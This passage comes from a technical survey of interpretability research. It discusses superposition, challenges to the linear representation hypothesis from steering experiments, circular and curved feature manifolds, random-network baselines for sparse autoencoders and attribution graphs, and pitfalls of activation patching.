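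The trained network assigned functions to overlapping groups of neurons, much as theorists had proposed, although the match wasn't exact. So training can produce computation in superposition when the loss favours it. Language models train on a different loss, and the study doesn't establish whether the same thing happens in networks with several layers.

### Interference and model size

A larger model might have less interference because it has more room. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) studies a related kind of interference, in which training on one task undoes what a model has just learned about another.

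They trained versions of the open model OLMo with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two invented tasks into the ordinary text, one on comparing tokens in a hidden order and one on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each task used 100 random tokens and had 10,000 examples, half of which they kept for testing. The examples appeared at rates from about a thousand per training batch to one every ten batches.

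Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also got unseen examples right. To find out why, the team measured the cosine similarity between the direction in which ordinary text pushed certain neurons and the direction that would improve the comparison task. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and fluctuated widely from batch to batch. In the billion-parameter model, it averaged almost exactly zero, so ordinary text did little to disturb what those neurons had learned about the task.

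The model also learned the comparison task less well when the team delivered the examples in larger, less frequent groups while keeping the task's overall frequency the same. This fits their explanation that a model has to retain what it learned from rare examples until it sees more of them, which larger models did better.

None of this measures interference weights, which connect features in a finished model. The theory behind the study also uses linear networks, which drop the features they have no room for instead of giving them overlapping directions. Larger OLMo models interfered less with their own learning, but they also represented more features of the invented tasks, so their wider residual streams were not necessarily less crowded.

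## The case that one direction can serve several concepts

Superposition and interference arise because different directions overlap, but a single direction could also have more than one meaning. Neither a dictionary nor an attribution graph would show this, because both give each direction one label. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Other researchers have found the reverse problem, in which one concept fills a plane or a curve and a dictionary splits it across many labels.

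### Addition and scaling

The linear representation hypothesis says that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt, a researcher at Columbia University, makes this more precise with two claims from a July 2024 update by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first, composition as addition, is that a model represents several features together by adding their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, is that the length of a feature's vector shows how strong the feature is, or how confident the model is that it is present. In Olah's example, a text is probably about Monday but leaves some doubt, so the model adds a shorter "Monday" vector.

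A sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes both claims, because its reconstruction is a sum of fixed directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's activation fᵢ. Attribution graphs rely on the same assumptions, since doubling a source's activation doubles its contribution to a later feature's input.

Hewitt credits Smith's 2024 post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* with separating a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear, from a weak one, in which only some are. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate linear representation, where the model represents features as directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover them. Classical results show that if only k of m features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k),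 which is only about 1,150 for 100 active features out of 10 million. A model could therefore represent every feature as a direction even if no single dot product could reliably recover any of them.

Detecting a concept in a model's activations is also different from making the model express it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formalized the hypothesis in two ways, one for output words and one for the context the model reads. They proved that the first connects to linear probes and the second to steering. A successful probe is therefore not necessarily evidence that adding the same vector will make the model express the concept.

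*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) states the mainstream view that empirical work "overwhelmingly supports" the hypothesis. It adds that a direction estimated from limited data may contain other concepts that happened to occur in the same texts. Hewitt agrees that probes and additive steering work well and that models contain a surprising amount of linear structure. The disagreement is whether researchers can rely on linearity when they haven't tested it.

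### Hewitt's two experiments

To steer a model, a researcher adds αv to its activations, where v is a vector and α is the strength. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes the common ways to obtain v. Difference-in-means, which needs no optimisation, takes the average activation on texts that show a concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. Other methods use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the wanted responses more likely.

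Hewitt used gradient descent with a likelihood objective regularised by KL divergence. In its usual form, such an objective minimises

−log p(wanted response | prompt, steering) + β × KL divergence from the unsteered model

The first term rewards the wanted behaviour. The second penalises other changes to the model's predictions, and the constant β sets the balance between the two terms. One of the four tasks was negative sentiment. If the steered model is asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, it should write text that another language model rates as negative.

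In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one direction for use at four strengths on common language models. At each strength, it steered the models towards one task and not the other three. If strength only scaled the effect, a longer vector would have produced more of the same behaviour.

The second experiment used two vectors, each of which steered the model toward its own task. Their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task, although it should have produced a mixture of the first two if adding vectors combines their concepts.

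### Why strength can change the meaning

Nothing in the design of a transformer prevents one direction from serving several concepts. Hewitt's earlier note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, points out that adding a vector v at one layer changes the input of every later block. Those blocks produce different outputs, so the final change is neither v nor a simple function of it. The note attributes this mostly to the nonlinearity in the MLP blocks and to normalisation.

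A few threshold units are enough to make a response depend on strength. If s is the strength of a direction, then

ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

is 0 up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and returns to 0 at 3 and beyond. Four such combinations, centred on different strengths, would give one direction four separate effects using only 12 units.

An equally simple example produces the second result. Suppose three tasks each have their own direction, and a task starts when its readout passes 0.5. The first steering vector gives readouts of 1, 0 and 0.4, so it starts only the first task. The second gives 0, 1 and 0.4, so it starts only the second. Their sum gives 1, 1 and 0.8, which starts all three, and if the third task suppresses the other two, only the third remains. In this example the model's own concepts are ordinary directions, and the steering vectors are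 mixtures of them.

Because the stream is normalised, adding a steering vector also makes everything else in it relatively smaller. If a perpendicular vector of length 10 is added to a stream of length 10, each contributes a component of 0.71 after rescaling to length 1. If the vector's length is 20, its component is 0.89 and the original stream's is 0.45. At length 100, the original stream's component falls to 0.10. A large α therefore strengthens the concept only slightly and mostly removes the context.

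Transcoders have thresholds too, so a replacement model could in principle respond to Hewitt's vectors as the real model does. The arrows in an attribution graph apply to the activation strengths that occurred on one prompt. Hewitt's results don't make those arrows wrong, but they make it risky to assume that a feature's label at one strength holds at another, for instance when a researcher finds what a feature does by multiplying its activation several times.

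### What an optimised vector can show

A critic can reply that these vectors are unnatural. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, so optimisation can adjust that many numbers to satisfy four tasks. Its success shows that one direction can be made to serve all four, but interpretability researchers want to know how the model itself uses that direction.

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a good example for the critic. It starts with a vector that makes a model answer in Python code, then trains new vectors to cause the same later activations, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 vectors had very similar effects. They can't all lie near a single "write code" direction, because the squared cosines between any fixed direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. With 800 vectors, the average squared cosine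 is at most 1/800, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.035.

The model probably doesn't have 800 separate concepts of writing code. More likely, later layers turn many different disturbances into the same response. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) also trained perpendicular vectors one after another and tested each alone. It rightly concludes only that those that worked establish "alternative useful interventions".

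Hewitt expected the objection and sees no reason to call SAE directions or differences in means more natural than vectors found by gradient descent. Averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and the vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

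The first part of this reply is fair, since an SAE direction also comes from optimisation. The point about quality is weaker, because optimisation selects vectors that steer well, and their success doesn't show that the model uses them on ordinary text. A vector can also help with several tasks without having several meanings, like the neuron that adds "John" for two unrelated facts.

The same two assumptions fail more mildly for vectors made without such a search. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered models with vectors for mathematical concepts, then had the unsteered model reread the output and measured how far its activations lay along each vector. At a steering strength of 0.3, 48 of 53 vectors moved their own concept in the right direction on R1-Qwen-32B, and 36 did on the smaller R1-Qwen-7B. In a test on 12 pairs of broad and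 narrow concepts, the broad concept's vector stopped doing so once the strength reached 1.3. At high strength, some vectors instead made the model write in the style of a mathematical derivation. This is closer to Hewitt's first result than a simple loss of effect would be, though a model pushed that far from its usual activations may not be using the direction normally.

Adding ordinary vectors is unreliable too. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) had little success in merging several behaviours into one vector. *ORBIT* (2026) gives a reason. In one layer, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, and those for "casual" and "empathetic" had one of 0.46. If all four have length 1, adding the first pair leaves each trait with 0.55 times its intended strength, while adding the second gives each 1.46 times. Overlapping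 directions explain these failures of independence without any change in what the vectors mean. Unlike Hewitt's sum, they don't produce an unrelated third behaviour.

Even an ordinary vector may not represent a single concept. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering effects varied between samples and were unreliable for many behaviours. Different training prompts also gave distinct directions for what was supposed to be the same behaviour.

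At least one network learned to give strength a separate meaning without anyone searching for it. Hewitt cites work by Csordás and others (2024) on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. When trained to repeat a sequence, these networks stored positions in onion-like layers that differed more in scale than in direction. Hewitt acknowledges that these networks are not obviously like large language models.

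*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) may already provide a usable definition of naturalness. To decide whether the points between two known representations mean anything to a model, Gupta et al. check whether ordinary inputs put activations there and whether those activations affect later behaviour in a way that fits the supposed meaning. One could test Hewitt's direction the same way, by measuring how strongly it occurs in ordinary text and whether the four strengths appear when the model is doing the four tasks.

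Without that evidence, Hewitt has shown that directions in general don't have one meaning each. That is enough to discredit a label based on steering at a single strength. The experiments don't show that the features a model uses change meaning with strength, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But the critics haven't shown that a dictionary's directions are the ones the model uses, and the differences between training runs are a reason to doubt it. The critics need to check each feature over its natural range of activation, because the hypothesis alone doesn't guarantee that a feature's label holds.

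### Days arranged in a circle

Some concepts need more than one dimension, whichever directions one chooses. Engels and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that models place the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and do the same with the months. Roughly, they count a representation as truly multi-dimensional if it can't be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

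An ideal week puts day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

so that neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. No single direction represents the day, because Monday and Tuesday differ in both coordinates. Adding also goes wrong in a way that recalls Hewitt's second experiment. The vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to one that points exactly at Tuesday, with a length of 1.25. A reader who expected "Monday and Wednesday" would get a third day, though here the reason is simply that the three days share a plane.

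A commenter on Smith's post took the circles as evidence that the one-dimensional account of features is incomplete, and thought that saving the strong hypothesis would mean "adding a lot of epicycles". Hewitt considers the circles a mild exception because a linear readout still works on them.

How to describe the circle depends on whether it is continuous. In layer 30 of the open model Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a day moved the day's representation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. That would fit a continuous circle representing time, but most points lay in seven clusters, with few between them.

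Gupta and colleagues tested the gaps, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day, fitted a smooth ring through the seven averages, and moved the model's activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The model's later behaviour changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. Small changes to the activation also had the least effect in seven narrow regions that ran outward through the days like the spokes of a wheel. Part of this pattern arose because the names of the days were possible output words, but some of it remained after the team excluded those words.

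Across 22 hours of the day, 99.8% of the variation between hours was outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, changing the hour shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as adding a phrase such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. When the team moved the representation halfway to the next day, the hour the model predicted barely changed. An equally large push along the part of the time difference outside that plane changed it by one to two hours.

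Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between the clusters either. Gupta and colleagues tested sentences such as one saying a flight usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday. As they changed the balance between the days, the activation moved mainly along the spokes rather than around the ring. This supports Olah's original Monday example, since the strength of the evidence for a day affected the length of its vector more than its angle. Activations again formed seven clusters in about 50,000 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day's name.

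Seven dictionary features would be a reasonable list of the states the model uses for weekdays, but the list would omit their calendar order. The result also concerns only one ring, and a concept with many possible values might fill its curve much more evenly.

### Counting characters along a curve

One such concept is the number of characters used so far in a line of text. A model has to track this count to decide where to break lines of fixed width, although it receives only tokens, not an image of the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the count on a curve that bends through a few dimensions. This curve is a simple example of a manifold, the general term for a smooth shape such as a line, a circle or a surface.

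The model adds up token lengths to find its position on the curve, and attention heads then "twist" the curve to compare that position with the line width. Dictionary features also describe the count, but each is active over only part of the count's range. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The researchers tested their account by intervening on the model.

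*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives further evidence that a model can use such a curve to make predictions. It followed a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks in artificial text. Early in training, removing the dimensions that hold the count had no effect. As the curve formed, removing them harmed the predictions more and more, and the model began to predict line breaks accurately at about the same time as the curve appeared.

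### How a dictionary cuts up a curve

Each SAE feature contributes only a non-negative multiple of one fixed direction, so representing a curve takes several features, each covering a short stretch. Suppose a quantity runs once around a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has evenly spaced directions in the same plane. Any point lies between two of these directions, so two active features can reconstruct it exactly. The table gives the average total activation this requires, which is the quantity the standard penalty applies to. The last column gives the largest squared error if only one feature may be active.

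| Dictionary features | Average total activation | Largest error with one active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 1.01 | 2.4% |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.6% |

Extra features always help, so the circle itself doesn't determine how many pieces training divides it into. That number depends on the size of the dictionary and on what else it needs to represent. This resembles ordinary feature splitting, except that the pieces have an order and distances between them, which a list of labels omits. A feature labeled "35 to 45 characters" might look clean in a graph even though it is one part of a structure that spans dozens of other features.

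The shared structure matters most when a model computes with it. For example, a layer could rotate the plane through 103 degrees to move any day forward by two. Expressed in seven dictionary features, this rotation becomes 49 virtual weights. The weight from "Monday" to "Wednesday" is 1, the weights to "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are 0.62, and the rest are negative. On a prompt about Monday, a graph might keep only the arrow to Wednesday, which looks like a memorised fact. A researcher who examined the other weights could easily mistake them for interference.

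In superposition in the strict sense, the overlapping concepts are unrelated, and the overlap only hurts the model. Neighbouring counts overlap because they are similar, and the model can use that similarity. Retraining should help distinguish the two kinds of overlap. In the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, interference between unrelated features changed with the random seed, whereas neighbouring counts should overlap every time. A model can also have both kinds at once, for example if the plane that represents weekdays overlaps with the plane for something unrelated.

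Researchers have begun to treat whole manifolds as the things to find. In their survey of related work, Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bhalla and others that makes manifolds the target of feature discovery, and one by Wurgaft and others that steers models along fitted curves. A natural way to extend an SAE would be to replace each term fᵢdᵢ with a function of a few coordinates, so that the reconstruction of an activation becomes

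x̂ = b + Σ gᵢ(zᵢ)

Here b is a constant, gᵢ describes a curve or surface, and zᵢ gives the position on it. An ordinary dictionary is the special case in which every gᵢ is a straight line from the origin. In the general form, the sparsity penalty would apply to the number of active shapes, so a character count would need one unit, with z giving its value.

Dictionaries of straight directions can make one structure look like many separate concepts. A dictionary of curves could have the opposite problem and make separate states look continuous, because a flexible enough curve can pass through any set of points, even unrelated ones. Gupta and colleagues showed that a smooth ring through the weekdays crosses regions that the model hardly uses. They also cite 2026 findings that similar shapes can arise from regularities in the training data, and that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle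 without using that circle to compute its answer.

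## Whether sparse features beat those found in random networks

A large enough dictionary might find tidy features even in a network that has learned nothing. A network with random weights can therefore serve as a null model, a comparison case for testing the main views of attribution graphs. A dictionary trained on it should look about as clean as one trained on a real language model if sparse training produces the cleanness, and less clean if the cleanness comes from what the language model has learned.

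Clean features are evidence of learning only if they are less common in a random model. Suppose 80% of a trained model's features are easy to describe. If 75% of a random model's features are too, then finding that a feature is easy to describe multiplies the odds that it came from the trained model by only 1.07. If the random model's figure is 20%, the odds are multiplied by 4.

### Transformers with random weights

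Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The second kept the trained token embeddings and output matrix and randomised everything else. The third was the model before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token appeared.

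They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from examples that activated it. They scored each description with a test called fuzzing, in which the same model is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the chance that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1.

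In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the random versions' activations about as well as the trained version's. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The scores therefore seem to stop separating trained from random versions in larger models, which are the ones people most want to interpret.

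The kind of randomisation also mattered. On some measures, the versions with noise matched to the trained weights were closer to the trained model than the untrained original was. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the overall size of the weights changes a lot during training. A null model that differs from the trained one in weight size as well as structure makes a method look better at detecting learned structure than it is.

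### What automatic scores measure

An automatic interpretability score measures whether a short description of a feature lets a language model recognise when the feature is active. A feature that fires on a single word scores very well in any network, because naming the word describes it perfectly. The score doesn't depend on whether the network uses the feature or whether producing it took any computation.

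Heap and colleagues expected random networks to yield simpler features, so they also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, across its strongest examples. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and about 2.1 for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random versions it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth, so their features mostly responded to one token or a few.

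The best reply to the overlapping scores is that a random network's features are easy to describe because they are close to a list of words, while a trained network's later features cover many words and are still describable. The comparison needs both describability and entropy, because the control had high entropy throughout even though nobody could describe its features. Entropy is also only a rough stand-in for abstractness, since a feature for three unrelated words has higher entropy than a feature for one without being more abstract.

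The descriptions contain information that the score leaves out. Gerasimov and colleagues compared descriptions of GPT-2 SAE features that almost never recurred across training runs with descriptions of features that nearly always did. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions in the first group and 11% in the second, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

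Gerasimov and colleagues also ran a random-network test, training SAEs with different seeds on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and checking whether the features recurred. On the trained GPT-2, about half the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs. On the random one, this stable group collapsed, although the SAEs could still get high automatic scores. This is good evidence that SAEs pick up something in a trained model that a random one lacks. Features could fail to recur even if random networks mainly preserve the identity of tokens, which are the same in every run. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had 16,384 features, so each run may have learned a different selection of tokens.

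Random networks also do worse when the concepts aren't visible in single tokens. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others (2024) that found SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from a random one. A knight fork depends on the whole position, so a network has to compute it. Much of language is easier to read from the words alone, so ordinary text is a weak test of whether an SAE has found anything the network learned.

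### Where the sparsity of a random network comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the tidy features in random networks. One is that the input is already in superposition and the network preserves it. For a single matrix this follows from treating an activation h as a sum of a few feature directions wᵢ with strengths fᵢ. Multiplying h by any matrix W gives

Wh = f₁(Ww₁) + f₂(Ww₂) + f₃(Ww₃) + …

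The directions have changed, but the same few features are active at the same strengths. A dictionary could learn the new directions, and its features would be as easy to describe as before, even if W is pure noise.

The other explanation is that random networks add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues compressed three features, each rarely large, into two dimensions and passed the data through a small random network with a ReLU. The data points lay along arms, one for each feature, and fewer points fell between the arms in the network's outputs than in its inputs.

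They also tested this by training SAEs on artificial data with many sparse features, and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. As expected, the SAEs needed much less activation to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise to a given accuracy. The difference was far smaller after both kinds of data had passed through a random two-layer network. The random network seems to make its output fairly easy to describe sparsely, whatever its input. Word vectors trained on real text were also easier to reconstruct sparsely than matching noise, though by a smaller margin, and they became easier still after passing through a random network.

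Heap and colleagues don't decide between the explanations, and both may be right. Descriptions failed in the control, where tokens had no consistent vectors, which suggests that added sparsity isn't enough to produce describable features. However, the control used trained weights. Either explanation weakens the common inference that a model learned to use superposition if its activations have a good sparse description, because the input text may already have this structure.

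### Dictionaries with random parts

Randomising the dictionary instead of the model tests whether good scores require a dictionary to have learned the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data, where they knew the right directions. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made 20 features active on average. They then trained four SAE designs with the same number of dictionary features and a target of 20 active ones, so the faults that other researchers had traced to overly small or sparse dictionaries should not have arisen.

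When the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. One of them matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for almost 60% of activations, so a dictionary can reconstruct the data fairly well without finding most of the features.

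TopK's success with equally common features shows that the data contained enough information to recover them. But the test's space is very crowded. With 20 unrelated features active in 100 dimensions, the noise on a readout is about √20/10, or 0.45. With 160 active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it would be about 0.26. Dictionaries may therefore recover features more easily in language models than in this test, although Korznikov and colleagues point out that real features are also correlated, which should make recovery harder.

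They then trained ordinary SAEs on real models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, alongside versions in which some of the encoder or decoder vectors stayed at or near their random starting values. A feature's encoder vector determines when it fires, and its decoder vector is the direction it adds to the SAE's output. The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 with 160 active features. Probing accuracy measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as a text's language or topic, and guessing would score 0.5.

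| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 on an automatic interpretability test, and the version with a nearly random decoder averaged 0.88. Guessing would again give 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests can't confirm that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

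The conclusion about the tests is sound, but "match" overstates how well the baselines did. They usually did worse than the trained SAE, though often only slightly. Across the models and designs tested, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a frozen version. It also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

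The best-performing version is also the least random. Its decoder vectors must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which still allows a component of up to 0.6 along a perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's stream typically overlap by only 0.02, so a vector could contain nearly thirty times as much of a real feature as it would by chance. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when a feature fires, which affects the interpretability score. Some of the agreement remains at a stricter minimum similarity of 0.95, where probing accuracy was 0.64 and causal editing 0.68.

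Freezing the encoder is a stricter test of what the features detect, and the gap in interpretability is large in this test. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder features scored above 0.7. Their probing accuracy of 0.64 probably depends heavily on the size of the dictionary, because among 73,728 random features, a few will track almost any concept by chance, and the probe picks the best one.

Causal editing has a different weakness. The test transfers feature activations between two words, for example from Tokyo to Paris, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen dictionary for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it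 scored 0.485. Every dictionary for that model, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so their near-equal scores are almost no evidence of how good the dictionaries are. At Gemma's layer 12 the test does distinguish between dictionaries, and the version with a fully frozen decoder achieved only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over doing nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and Heap and colleagues say much the same about theirs. A score that doesn't separate learned features from random ones doesn't show that a dictionary has failed, but it removes a reason people often gave for trusting dictionaries. For instance, the higher scores of larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on automatic tests support attribution graphs less than they would if random baselines scored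 badly.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, and about 5% of tests on pure noise pass the usual threshold. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem because many of its methods, including SAEs and some ways of finding circuits, can return plausible explanations of random networks.

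Their proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher chooses a set of questions to ask about the network, a class of allowed explanations and a measure of error. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions of D(network's answer, answer according to e)

For an attribution graph, the questions could be what happens to the output when each feature is suppressed, the allowed explanations could be graphs with at most 50 nodes, and D could be the difference between the predicted and actual effects. The researcher should report the error that remains, the uncertainty of the estimate, and how the same method does on a null model. With several random networks, the last comparison gives a p-value:

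p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues compared linear probes on trained models with probes on 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, detected the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In a small Pythia model, the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the locations of places. Adding random layers on top reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones. In each case, someone who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited the model's layers with information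 that was largely present in the words.

These tests concern probes, so they don't show that dictionary features fail in the same way, but they do show why the choice of null matters. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed anything, whereas keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the layers tests whether the trained layers did. Randomly rotating a representation or using a half-trained model would test different things.

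A null model can't solve every problem that Méloux and colleagues raise. In one of their examples, a network copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both all reproduce the output perfectly, and choosing the smallest leaves a tie between the first two. All three would easily beat a random network. Intervening on both units distinguishes them. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. Méloux and colleagues think such ambiguity is a deeper problem for interpretability than false positives.

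### A null model for attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* and its successors include many checks, but the published results discussed so far don't include a comparison with graphs from a random network. Such a comparison would need to change only the model, so a researcher would randomise the weights, train a new CLT of the same size and sparsity on the same text, and build graphs for the same prompts with the same pruning rule. The researcher could then compare how many nodes survive pruning, how much of the influence comes from error nodes, and how often people can explain a graph without knowing which model it came from.

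A baseline is especially important for the number of surviving nodes, because that number depends on how unevenly influence is distributed. Suppose a graph has 1,000 nodes and pruning keeps the smallest set that carries 80% of the total influence. If all nodes have equal influence, 800 survive. If influence falls in proportion to 1/rank, about 220 survive, and if in proportion to 1/rank², only three do. A random network whose features have a few very strong activations could therefore yield a small graph without having learned anything.

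Comparing a trained model with a fully random network is somewhat unfair, because the random network has no sensible answer to explain. It will rank some token first after "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", but there is no reason to expect it to compute intermediate steps. Half-trained models, or trained models with only a few layers randomised, would be closer matches. Freezing a CLT's decoder vectors at random values while leaving the language model intact would test whether the graph depends on the features the CLT learned. Korznikov and colleagues note that their method applies to transcoders but haven't tried it on them.

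Shuffling the arrows of a finished graph while preserving how many enter and leave each node takes much less computation. People have done this to look for unusual patterns of connection, but this method takes the features and pruning as given, so it can't show whether either one created the simplicity. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop paper on borrowing measures from the study of brain networks, argues more generally that such measures become useful only once researchers state what the graph represents and which null model they are using.

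In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test of the arrows themselves. They trained one SAE on the input of an MLP block and another on its output, then measured how much each active output feature changed when each active input feature changed slightly. With 32 features active on each side, there are up to 1,024 such connections per token. They also trained pairs of SAEs with an added penalty on these connections, and repeated everything on models with random weights.

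The trained Pythia 410M had fewer strong connections than the random one. The difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs but much larger with the added penalty, because the penalty removed far more connections in the trained model than in the random one. If sparse training alone made the connections sparse, it should have worked about equally well on both models. Farnik and colleagues infer that sparse connections are partly something models learn.

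This result is better evidence for attribution graphs than anything in the automatic scores. But it covers only single MLP blocks in small models, and leaves out attention, CLTs and pruning. Counting connections above a fixed size can also mislead, because a network whose connections are all weak would seem to have few of them. The small difference for ordinary SAEs suggests that dictionaries trained only for sparse activations don't line up especially well with the model's computation. The transcoders behind attribution graphs are trained on the MLP block's computation, so they might show a larger advantage over a random network, but this hasn't been tested.

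## What interventions and known circuits can settle

Running a method on a random network shows what results it gives when there is nothing to find. To test a particular explanation of a trained model, researchers change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. They can switch off a component (ablation), add a vector to the activations (steering), or copy in an activation from another prompt (patching).

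A successful intervention shows that a component can affect the output, but a feature's label usually implies more than that. The label "Texas" implies that the feature is active when the text implies Texas, and that later layers use it to infer facts about Texas. If ablating the feature stops the model from answering "Austin", the feature may carry information about Texas, or the model may need it for any sentence of this form. If steering with the feature makes the model write about Texas, later layers respond to that direction, but the model may never use it on ordinary text.

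Patching seems to avoid this problem because the new value comes from the model's own processing of another prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes storing one component's activation on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component seems to carry the landmark's location, but the paper found that this inference can fail when the patch copies only one direction of the activation.

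### A patch through an unused pathway

Suppose a component has activation h_A on prompt A and h_B on prompt B. Patching from A into B along a direction v of length 1 gives

patched activation = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Patching along v changes the output only if the activation's value along v differs between the two prompts and later parts of the model respond to v. A direction can meet both conditions even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose v is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions. One is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the prompts but doesn't affect later layers. The other is dormant, meaning that later layers would respond to it but it has the same value on both prompts. The disconnected direction makes the value along v differ between the prompts. The patch then adds that difference along both directions, which activates the dormant one and changes the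 output.

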